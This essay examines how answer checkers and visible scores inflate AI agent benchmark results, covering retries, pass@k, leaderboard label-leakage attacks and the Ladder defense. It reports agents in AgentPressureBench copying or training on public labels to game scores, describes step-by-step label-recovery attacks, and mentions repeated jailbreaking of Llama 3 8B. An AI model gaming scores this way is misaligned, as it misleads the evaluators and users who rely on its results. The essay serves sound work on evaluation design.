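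Even a strong model's output deserves less trust when it hasn't been checked. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, catalogues over a hundred groups of results in computer science, combinatorics and related fields that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 2026, and marks which groups have a Lean version. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the results without one "could have issues". The same model wrote both kinds, so the reason to trust the Lean results more is that they were checked.

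Search can also improve an answer that has a numerical score. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best. Wei calls it a very clever form of guess-and-check and credits it with several mathematical and operational innovations. One of the problems it worked on was like this: find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Anyone can confirm that the 11 fit and measure the outer one. If the layout is smaller than every earlier layout, it remains so whether the system tried ten arrangements or ten million. (The measurement alone can't show that no smaller layout exists.)

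Machine learning researchers usually distrust a system tuned and tested on the same problem, because it may fail on new ones. Wei points out that this objection doesn't apply when the problem is unsolved and valuable, since nobody needs the solution to generalize. This is a good defense of AlphaEvolve, whose users want the solution itself, such as a hexagon layout. But it is a poor defense of an autonomy score, because people read a benchmark to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, some of which will have no evaluator.

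### Testing for the most a system can do

Safety testers have a different reason to allow an oracle. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their systems need. For that purpose, underestimating a dangerous system is worse than overestimating a harmless one. A tester should therefore give the agent every aid a determined user could build, including retries and a checker.

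The argument is particularly strong for the dangers METR studies. In the AXRP interview, Rein says METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because its most worrying scenarios depend on those abilities. Much of this work provides feedback. A hacker trying to break into a server usually finds out quickly whether the attack worked, and can try something else if it didn't.

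Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, which includes improving its instructions, tools and agent software. Kwa and colleagues say that elicitation can make a very large difference and that they put only limited effort into it, so their results are "a reasonable lower bound". They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models on the same software with minor changes at most.

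The computing for more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, at about $144 an hour. A user could often have bought ten attempts for the price of one expert, and earlier research had found that taking the best of several attempts substantially improved results on some of the tasks. In the earlier example, the 20% success rate rises to 89% with ten attempts. Someone who can recognize the right answer has access to the 89% system, so a safety tester who reported 20% would be misleading the public.

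But this reasoning covers only aids that a user could build. A program that compares the agent's answer with a stored solution is no use to someone who doesn't have the solution. Supplying such a program may raise the score above what any user could achieve, but the score may still be too low without it, because somebody may later find better instructions or tools. So an oracle score is not a true upper bound, although people often treat it as one.

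Oracle scores are most useful for safety when they are low. Suppose an agent fails a task in 100 independent attempts. An evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate per attempt is below 3%, because an agent with a 3% success rate would fail that often less than 5% of the time. If the agent could also see a verdict after each attempt and still never succeeded, the result is even more reassuring. A high score is more ambiguous. It is a warning if criminals would have a similar checker, but if they wouldn't, the agent needs to be tested again without one.

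Rein accepts that METR may overestimate AI in general by testing areas where developers have concentrated their efforts. But Rein argues that if the developers' methods are general, they could soon apply them elsewhere, so strength in software may be an early sign of strength in other work. METR also chose software because programs can check the results. That is a good reason to start there, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the economy is similar.

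### Equal feedback for people and agents

People rarely work without feedback either. A programmer runs the code, reads the error and tries again. If human participants in a test can do this and agents can't, the comparison is unfair to the agents.

METR's time-horizon work largely avoids this problem, because Kwa and colleagues gave people and agents the same resources. For HCAST, the largest group of longer tasks, people worked in the same computer environment as the agents. On RE-Bench, the agents could see the scoring function, and the people presumably could too. METR told the people to get the best score they could in eight hours. It also let them use AI tools, which may have raised the human average that agents had to match.

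A visible scoring function is not always an oracle. One RE-Bench task is to find the best settings for a large training run using only experiments less than a fiftieth of its size, so neither a person nor an agent can test an answer at full scale.

In one respect, the grader helped the people more than the agents, because METR based the length of a task on successful human attempts only. Just 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter and so tends to understate what the models can do. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people in the same way as for the models. It was only about an hour and a half, although METR was paying people to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, because the payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up.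 Even so, critics who want blind scores for agents should not compare those scores with a person who always succeeds.

However, equal access to an oracle can help agents more than people, because agents can usually make attempts faster and at lower cost. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of success per attempt and an agent has a 10% chance. Both have an oracle and a working day, which gives the person time for two attempts and the agent time for thirty. If the attempts are independent, the person has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once and the agent has a 96% chance. This comparison is fair if the job also provides an oracle, but it would mislead an employer who has to review every attempt.

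Getting feedback at work often carries a risk, too. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a single mistake is penalized in very few of their tasks, apart from submitting an HCAST answer too early, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess. A surgeon also learns from results but can't try thirty versions of an operation on the same patient. The fairness argument therefore justifies giving agents the same feedback that people get on the job, with the same consequences for mistakes, but not giving agents and people unlimited verdicts without penalty.

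## When search can replace understanding

An agent with an oracle can get a right answer because it knows how to solve the problem, or because it tries candidates until one passes. The oracle score is the same in both cases, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

An evaluator can test three things that people usually mean by "understanding". An agent that understands a task should be able to solve a close variant, predict the oracle's verdict before asking for it, and explain why its answer is right. The program that opens a file by counting up from 0000 fails all three tests. If someone changes the code, the program has to start again. It has no basis for expecting one code to work rather than another, and the only reason it could give for its answer is that the file opened.

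Tests of understanding sometimes give conflicting results. An experienced mechanic can often tell that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain how they know, and a language model can write a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. Success on a new variant of the problem is probably the hardest result to fake.

Understanding matters when a reader uses the score to predict how the agent will do on the next task. That prediction is least reliable when there are few plausible answers, the agent can query the oracle easily and without limit, each query reveals a lot, and nobody retests the result on fresh data.

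### Few answers and many calls

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model got every problem right at least once. Blind guessing would have needed far fewer attempts, since a hundred random picks from 30 values have a 97% chance of including the right one. With only five calls to the oracle, a guesser who never repeats an answer succeeds 17% of the time, so limiting calls removes most of the benefit of guessing.

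Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which a model's success rate per attempt is at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ

With ten attempts, 89% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.2. A high pass@10 therefore mostly reflects how many tasks the model can solve occasionally, and is weak evidence of how many it can solve reliably.

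The two measures can rank models differently. On probability problems unlike those in training, the original Qwen model overtook versions with extra reinforcement learning when each model had many attempts. But across five types of problem, the original reached an 80% success rate on only 1.1% of problems, compared with 23.3% for the best of the trained versions. An evaluator who allowed thousands of oracle calls could have picked the less dependable model.

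### Unequal tasks

The earlier figure of 89% for ten attempts assumed that every task had the same 20% success rate. Real benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones, and the mix matters a great deal. These three imaginary benchmarks all give a blind score of 20%:

| Success rate per attempt | Ten attempts with an oracle | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every task | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
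| 1 on a fifth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the second benchmark, ten attempts solve 99.4% of the tasks that the agent can solve at all. In the third, retrying does not help.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting a benchmark's mean success rate into the formula for independent attempts overstates the gain from retries unless the tasks are all equally hard. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − q)^k, where q is the agent's success rate on a task. This function is convex in q, so its average over unequal tasks is higher than its value at the average q. However many attempts the agent makes, its score can't exceed the share of tasks on which its success rate is above zero.

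Current agents show the same pattern. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on visual software engineering, includes 29 game tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of them (37.9%) on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 (62%) within three. It solved ten (34.5%) on all three attempts. With the same 37.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the model would have been expected to solve about 76% of the tasks within three attempts and about 5% on all three.

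GPT-5's uneven results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours suggest a similar limit. It failed every attempt at a third of them. Unless it would have solved some of those with more attempts, ten attempts with an oracle would raise its success rate only from about a half to about two-thirds. That is much less than the independent-attempts formula predicts, which is a reason to treat the fourteen-fold increase in the time horizon, calculated earlier, as an extreme case.

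Repeated failures on the same task can reflect the task's difficulty rather than any influence of one attempt on the next. Bay and Yearick examined five separate sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The success rate on a given problem barely changed from session to session, and nearly all the correlation between attempts came from some problems being harder than others. This result applies to attempts that start afresh. An agent that reads each verdict and changes its approach may succeed more often than the formula predicts from its first-attempt rate, because its later attempts can have a higher chance of success.

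### Why the curve keeps rising

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many more problems the models of the time could solve with repeated attempts. They use the term coverage for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which is pass@k averaged over a benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On a set of competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

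Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. Some of the gain from retries could have come from attempts passing by chance, because 11.3% of the issues had test suites that gave inconsistent results for the same code. The results were similar when those issues were removed.

Coverage often rose almost in a straight line when Brown and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of attempts. They fitted the curves with

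log c ≈ a · k^b

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. The slow rise is puzzling at first. On any single task with a success rate above zero, the chance of failing every time shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt, so coverage ought to approach its limit very quickly.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) attributes the slow fall in a benchmark's average failure rate to the spread of difficulty across tasks. The failure rate on each task falls exponentially with repeated attempts, but some tasks have tiny success rates, and these account for most of the remaining failures once the easier tasks are solved. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% of tasks unsolved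 and a hundred leave 1%. By comparison, a single task with a success rate of one half has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts.

More precisely, if the density of tasks with a small success rate q is proportional to q^(b − 1), with b > 0, the average failure rate after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). When b is 0.3, halving the failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relationship. An exception supports this explanation. When researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to break its safety rules, every prompt eventually worked. With no tail of very hard prompts, the failure rate fell faster than a power law.

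A coverage curve that is still rising after a thousand attempts therefore doesn't show that the model is getting better at the tasks. On most of the newly solved tasks, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the model doesn't learn from one attempt to the next, its blind success rate on each task determines the oracle score at every k. Publishing those rates gives readers all the information in the oracle score, except about tasks whose success rates are too small to measure.

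A rare success can still come from sound reasoning rather than a lucky guess. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to school mathematics problems and found it valid in over 90% of cases. On problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, one was invalid, and three were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

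Recognizing correct answers was harder than generating them. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the same model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one answer per problem without the answer key, either by majority vote or with a separate model that scored the solutions. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick point out that a vote selects the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, further attempts only strengthen its majority.

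### How verdicts leak the answer

An agent that guesses uses each verdict only to learn whether one candidate is correct. A numerical score can reveal much more, sometimes enough to reconstruct the answer key.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which agents must decide whether each of 613 stretches of human DNA is a promoter, a region that helps start the reading of a gene. Agents are meant to find a specialist model, fine-tune it for this task and run it. The score is a correlation coefficient, but the leak is easiest to see with plain accuracy.

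If an oracle returned the exact accuracy, an agent could first submit "no" for all 613 items. It could then change the first answer to "yes" and submit again. A rise in accuracy would mean the first label is "yes", and a fall would mean "no". Repeating this for each item would recover every label in at most 614 calls. The agent would need no model or knowledge of biology, and it wouldn't have to open the file of DNA sequences. It would get a perfect score on these items but could only guess on a second set of sequences.

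Choosing submissions more carefully reduces the number of calls needed. Each score can take one of 614 values, so it carries at most about 9.3 bits of information, and no method can guarantee finding all 613 yes/no labels in fewer than 67 calls. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that there is a set of submissions that is enough to find every label, and that the size of this set grows more slowly than the number of items.

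Log loss, a common score for probabilistic predictions, can reveal labels even faster because it depends on how confident each prediction was. An attacker can give different items different confidences so that different sets of labels produce different totals, then infer the labels from the score. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) reports fully recovering up to 10,000 labels with one scoring call for every five labels and only milliseconds of computing. Adding random noise to the score is a weak defense. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) describes attacks that still work on noisy scores. It also describes a way to hide an attack inside an ordinary-looking neural network, which would make it hard to spot in an agent's code.

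All these attacks are deliberate, and agents do not necessarily use the leaks available to them. In their oracle experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues flagged only 4.4% of runs as likely hill-climbing, where the agent improves its answer by following the score.

### Limiting the feedback

Machine learning competitions had this problem long before agent benchmarks did. A participant who submits often and studies the public leaderboard can end up with a model that fits the leaderboard's data but performs poorly on other data. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. If a submission beats the participant's best score so far by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

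In the DNA example, changing one answer moves accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. With a two-point margin, the agent would see the same score again and learn nothing about that label.

The proof that this works is a counting argument. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of η the leaderboard can show only about 1/η improvements. A complete record of its feedback over k submissions fits into about (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits. For a thousand submissions and a margin of 0.02, that is roughly 920 bits, too few to encode 4,000 yes/no labels. A short record allows only a limited number of possible submissions, and with enough test data, none of them is likely to look much better than it is.

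In Blum and Hardt's worst-case comparison, the error of an ordinary leaderboard with n test items and k submissions can grow in proportion to √(k/n), so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 4,000 test items, the same increase in submissions raises this bound by only about a tenth. The guarantee is loose for a test set of that size, but the Ladder did well when Blum and Hardt attacked it.

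Blum and Hardt's attack requires only scores. The attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt simulated 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. By a rough calculation, a thousand random lists would raise the apparent accuracy on those 4,000 labels to about 61%, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at 50%. In the simulation, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading as submissions increased, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

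Honest participants lost little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the new ranking differed only slightly from the original. There had been little overfitting to correct. One reason they offer is that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last already behave much as the Ladder would make them.

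In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) have since tested the idea on AI agents. Their agents, built on Claude Opus, developed machine learning models for eight datasets. After each submission, some agents saw the full validation score, and others saw only a single bit indicating whether the new model beat their best so far. The agents with one bit did as well or better, so they evidently didn't need detailed feedback to make progress.

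Limiting the oracle to one bit per call is not enough. If it reports every improvement, however small, changing one answer at a time still recovers all 613 DNA labels. Blum and Hardt prevent this by requiring each improvement to exceed the margin. Bertran and colleagues instead limit the number of calls. With at most 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that the reported accuracy is within 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. The limit has to cover all copies of an agent together, because running a hundred copies is easy. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls.

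Bertran and colleagues also devised something close to a test of understanding. After an agent developed a good model, a second AI summarized its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model using only that note and the training data, without the validation set. Notes of 32 tokens were largely enough. In one language-modeling task, 16 tokens were enough to preserve performance, but eight were not. A note that short cannot hold thousands of validation labels, so anything it passes on must be a general method.

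Agents were given the validation data and told to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on data they had never seen. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short note.

### Copied labels in AgentPressureBench

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user keeps demanding a higher score from an agent. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine learning tasks, based mainly on Kaggle competitions. In each round, the agent edits its code and the evaluator computes a public and a private score. The simulated user tells the agent the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The private score is computed on separate data, and the agent sees neither that data nor the private score.

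The experiment ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs in all. An AI judge checked the agents' code for use of the public labels as a shortcut, and its verdicts matched those of most human reviewers in 92% of a sample. The main results report such code in 403 runs, about 30%, but the paper's conclusion gives 462. The shortcut appeared in every task, and agents with better private scores tended to use it more often.

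Public scores could rise substantially without any gain on fresh data. In a pilot study with census records, all ten runs reached 100% on the public data, while private accuracy averaged about 81%. On a task of locating characters in old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. It had converted the answers in the public file into the required format, so it had no method for pages without answers.

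These runs clearly fail the fresh-variant test, but they show little about search. The agent could open the file containing the public labels, so it had no need to infer them from 614 verdicts. Of the 1,107 rounds that the judge marked as exploitative, 52.6% copied the labels into the predictions and 47.0% trained on them. (A round could fall into more than one category.) Only 9.6% used the labels to tune settings, which is the closest of these to searching with a score.

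AgentPressureBench therefore can't show how misleading a score would be if the labels were hidden. In Bertran and colleagues' main experiments, the labels were hidden, and the agents showed little sign of overfitting. Both experiments suggest that, for present agents, readable labels are a more serious problem than a visible score. This may not hold for future agents, because the attacks on scores are published and easy to program.

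The visible score affected how the agents behaved. In a smaller experiment with four agents and three tasks, Chen and colleagues varied the tone of the user's messages. The agents first took a shortcut in round 20 on average when the user was mildly encouraging, and in round 4 when the user was insistent. An explicit instruction not to use the public labels for training, tuning or prediction cut the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%, or one run in twelve. On a task of rewriting Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.97 without the instruction, and both scores were 0.97 with it. The shortcut had inflated the public score, but the agent also had a method that worked.

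### Where guessing is hopeless

A long proof or program is harder to find by search than a number or a list of labels. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step and only one that works, there are 10^50 candidates. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered a negligible fraction.

With a proof checker, success depends almost entirely on how good the candidate proofs are. A model that picks the right step half the time will need about 10^15 attempts on average to complete a 50-step proof, while one that picks the right step 90% of the time will need about 200. Only the second model can make practical use of the checker. In a single attempt without a checker, it would succeed on just 0.5% of such proofs, which makes it look almost useless, although with a checker it would find one in an afternoon.

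Brown and colleagues found this kind of contrast in Pythia, a family of small models. With 10,000 attempts, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems where only the final answer counted. On competition programming, every Pythia model they tested, including one about 75 times as large, still scored zero after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues note that the models had probably seen little code in training, so the comparison isn't clean. Even so, models that couldn't write a plausible program gained nothing from having the oracle.

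A longer answer makes a task harder to solve by search only if the oracle judges the whole answer at once. A four-digit lock has 10,000 codes, but if it showed how many digits were correct, anyone could open it in at most 37 tries by changing one digit at a time. Similarly, an agent whose program has to pass 50 separate tests may be able to pass them one by one if it sees each result, since it can write a special case for every input. Proof checkers are harder to exploit this way because they can confirm that each step is valid but don't show whether it brings the proof closer to the theorem.

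## How scores change when the oracle is removed

An experimenter can measure how much a score depends on an oracle by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Subtracting the blind score from the oracle score includes everything the agent gains by trying again, while subtracting the self-checked score shows only what the oracle's verdicts add. Researchers have made both comparisons, and they can give very different numbers.

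### Quiz questions and puzzles

One early example is Reflexion, the agent from the HumanEval comparison that writes itself a note after each failure. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used different feedback for different tasks. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent was told whether each answer matched the answer key. It never saw the key, but this feedback was a success oracle. On 100 questions, GPT-4 went from 39% to 51% when it had to look up the articles, and from 68% to 80% when it was given the relevant text. The notes probably account for some of the gain, because plain retries solved none of the questions that the agent had failed at first.

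On programming problems, the agent had no oracle and wrote its own tests. Success on HumanEval rose from 80% to 91%, but on MBPP, another set of Python problems, it fell from 80% to 77%. The agent's tests were much worse on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests but kept the notes on 50 hard Rust problems. Success fell from 68% to 52%, below the 60% that GPT-4 achieved in one attempt. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program already worked, so it made changes that broke working programs.

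*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether gains like those on HotPotQA remain without the answer key. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice. In the oracle version, the experimenters stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. Without the oracle, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

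GPT-4's first answers were right on 95.5% of a sample of grade-school math problems. After self-correction, its score rose to 97.5% with the oracle and fell to 89.0% without it. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 started at 75.8% and ended at 89.7% with the oracle and 41.8% without it. Scores can't fall with the oracle because the experimenters never let the model reconsider a right answer. Huang and colleagues point out that the key to successful self-correction is to avoid changing right answers to wrong ones, and the oracle made those changes impossible.

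Even with the oracle, GPT-3.5 gained only slightly more on CommonSenseQA by reviewing its work than it would have by guessing at random, and GPT-4 gained less. Each question has five options, so two more random guesses, without repeating an option, would fix half the wrong answers on average. That would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, almost as high as it got by reviewing its work. GPT-4's score rose from 82.0% to 85.5% with review, but random guesses would have raised it to 91%.

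*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) avoided this problem by using puzzles with many possible answers. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph coloring, it had to color the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a color. In Blocksworld, it had to find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problem with unrelated words. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 itself or a reliable program checked its answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems it solved.

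| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program says right or wrong | Program also names the first error | Same question up to 15 times, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

When GPT-4 checked its own work on graph coloring, it failed mainly by rejecting correct answers. In a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so the loop kept replacing good answers until the rounds ran out. Asking the same question repeatedly with no feedback worked about as well as telling GPT-4 what was wrong. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Blocksworld doesn't quite fit that conclusion, since naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%.

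Like the MD5 task, each of these puzzles gives enough information to check an answer, and an agent that can run Python could write the checking program in a few lines. Removing the oracle would therefore probably lower a current agent's score much less than it lowered GPT-4's.

### Reasoning models

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that these models have little or no "blind spot", the tendency to miss an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that an extra correction step gives such models only marginal gains, possibly because they already correct themselves as they reason. So the harm self-review did in 2023 may no longer be typical. But a model that corrects some of its errors before answering could still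 gain a lot from learning that its answer is wrong.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute nearly repeated the 2023 comparison with reasoning models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing up to 999 submissions per task. In one condition, the model learned whether each submission was right, and the run ended at the first success. In the other, it saw only "Your answer has been saved" and could then refine the answer or try something different. A run also ended if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

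A model's first submission gives a blind score, although a model that expects more chances may submit sooner. With the oracle, models improved on that score by 25.2 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and by 16.0 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Without the oracle's verdicts, they improved by 9.3 and 12.7 points, respectively. The oracle's effect was statistically significant on these two benchmarks but not on the other three, which covered command-line work, mathematics and medicine. The mathematics set had only 12 problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect there.

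The gains without verdicts overstate what models can do unaided, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right, whether or not the model knew which one. When they counted a single fixed submission instead, such as the last, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell furthest on the medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models settled on right answers and kept them. The 3.3-point difference between the two conditions on that benchmark is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an oracle adds for a model that can already retry.

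The effect on HLE was nearly five times as large. The models had no tools there, so they couldn't test an answer by running code, and a verdict was the only new information they could get. An "incorrect" verdict also gave them a reason to keep searching when they would otherwise have soon repeated a confident wrong answer and ended the run. This can't be the full explanation, because the models also had no tools on the medical questions, where the oracle made no significant difference.

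McFadyen and colleagues also used results from two cybersecurity suites, including 71 capture-the-flag tasks, but all of those runs had the oracle, so the results can't show how much lower the scores would have been without it.

### A scoring tool for scientific agents

Wiedmann and colleagues tested agents that had to find and operate a specialist model, one that scientists had trained for a particular kind of data. The four tasks were to classify the DNA sequences described earlier, predict how 300 RNA molecules fold, estimate from images how far the light of 20 galaxies had shifted toward red (which indicates their distance), and answer 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions. Agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and were given anything from the task alone to full instructions for completing it.

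In the oracle version, agents also had a tool that scored their current submission against the reference solution whenever they called it. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated all the settings with this tool on two openly available models, Qwen-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, for a total of 4,800 runs.

The tasks use different scores, so the main measure is the share of a gap that the agent closes:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

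S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model answering alone, and R is the specialist model's score when someone operates it properly. On the DNA task, B was −0.030 and R was 0.746, so an agent with an S of 0.625 closed about 84% of the gap between B and R. The measure works only where the specialist is better than the language model, which excludes the astronomy questions. The first four rows of this table pool the other three tasks.

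| Average per completed run | Qwen-122B, no oracle | Qwen-122B, oracle | Step-3.7-Flash, no oracle | Step-3.7-Flash, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.026 |
| Cost | $0.245 | $0.358 | $0.126 | $0.177 |
| Time | 346 s | 453 s | 369 s | 455 s |
| Accuracy on astronomy questions | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.721 |

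The oracle raised both models' scores on every task, but only by about 10 points of the gap for Qwen and 2 for Step. Costs rose by 40% or more. Calibration error is the score an agent predicts for itself minus the score it gets, on the same scale as G, so the positive values mean agents were overconfident. The error fell sharply with the oracle, but that doesn't show that agents became better judges of their work, because an agent with the oracle can read its score.

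One reason for Step's small gain is that it often didn't call the oracle. It made no calls in 38% to 49% of its runs on the three pooled tasks, depending on the task, compared with 4% to 28% for Qwen. Some of those runs may have ended before there was anything to score. The averages include runs without calls, so they measure the effect of having an oracle available. If only the runs that called the oracle benefited, the effect of using it is larger. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes a similar problem in teams of agents where a reviewer agent had to approve every submission. In 84 of 316 failed runs, the team ran out of budget before submitting an answer, so it got no feedback from the evaluator.

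An agent can consult an oracle and still miss the solution, as happened on the astronomy questions. The specialist model for this task gets 67% right, while the language model that runs the agent gets about 97% right by itself. The best approach is to ignore the specialist, but in the main experiments 99.8% of runs used it. With the oracle, accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points. Qwen typically called the tool once and moved on. An agent can't tell from a score of 71% that 97% is possible, so 71% may have seemed good enough.

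Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if it made at least five oracle calls and at least half of its repeated calls followed only file edits, with no code run in between. This rule caught 210 runs, mostly on the galaxy task, where the most extreme runs made up to 111 calls. Excluding them changed Qwen's result from 0.923 to 0.922 and Step's from 0.889 to 0.878. The scores barely change, as Wiedmann and colleagues say, but Step's gain from the oracle falls from 0.024 to 0.013.

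The rule also misses a common kind of search, in which an agent changes a setting, reruns its code, checks the score and keeps the best version. With only 20 galaxies in the test, one setting may outscore the others partly by luck.

### Why the measured effect may be too small

The experiment covers thousands of runs and changes little besides access to the oracle, so it is good evidence that an oracle can have a modest effect even when it reports exact scores on demand. However, several features of the design limit how much the oracle could help.

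One reason removing an oracle may change scores only slightly is the measure, G, which is the share of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist that a run closes. On the galaxy task, the language model alone scores −2.701 and the specialist scores 0.753. Always guessing the average redshift would score 0, which closes 78% of the gap. An oracle that turned a useless run of this kind into one that matched the specialist would therefore raise G by only 0.22. In the main experiments, more than half of the completed runs on this task failed to do clearly better than the average guess, so this limit applies to many of them.

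Another factor is the recipe, the full instructions for operating the specialist that agents received in a quarter of the settings. In the main experiments, every completed galaxy run with the recipe matched the specialist's score, so an oracle could have raised scores very little.

The time limit probably affected the result too. Twenty minutes leaves little time to act on a bad score, especially when each new attempt requires retraining a model. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found that Anthropic's Opus did more work and scored higher with twice the time limit. Agents that work for hours could benefit more from an oracle, although they would also have more time to check their own work.

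The measured effect could also be too large, because only completed runs receive a score. In the main experiments, completion ranged from 62% on RNA folding to 95% on the astronomy questions. The oracle runs took longer under the same limits. If the extra calls pushed some weak runs past the deadline, the oracle average would rise without any run getting better. The measured effect could instead be too small if agents used the scores to finish runs they would otherwise have abandoned.

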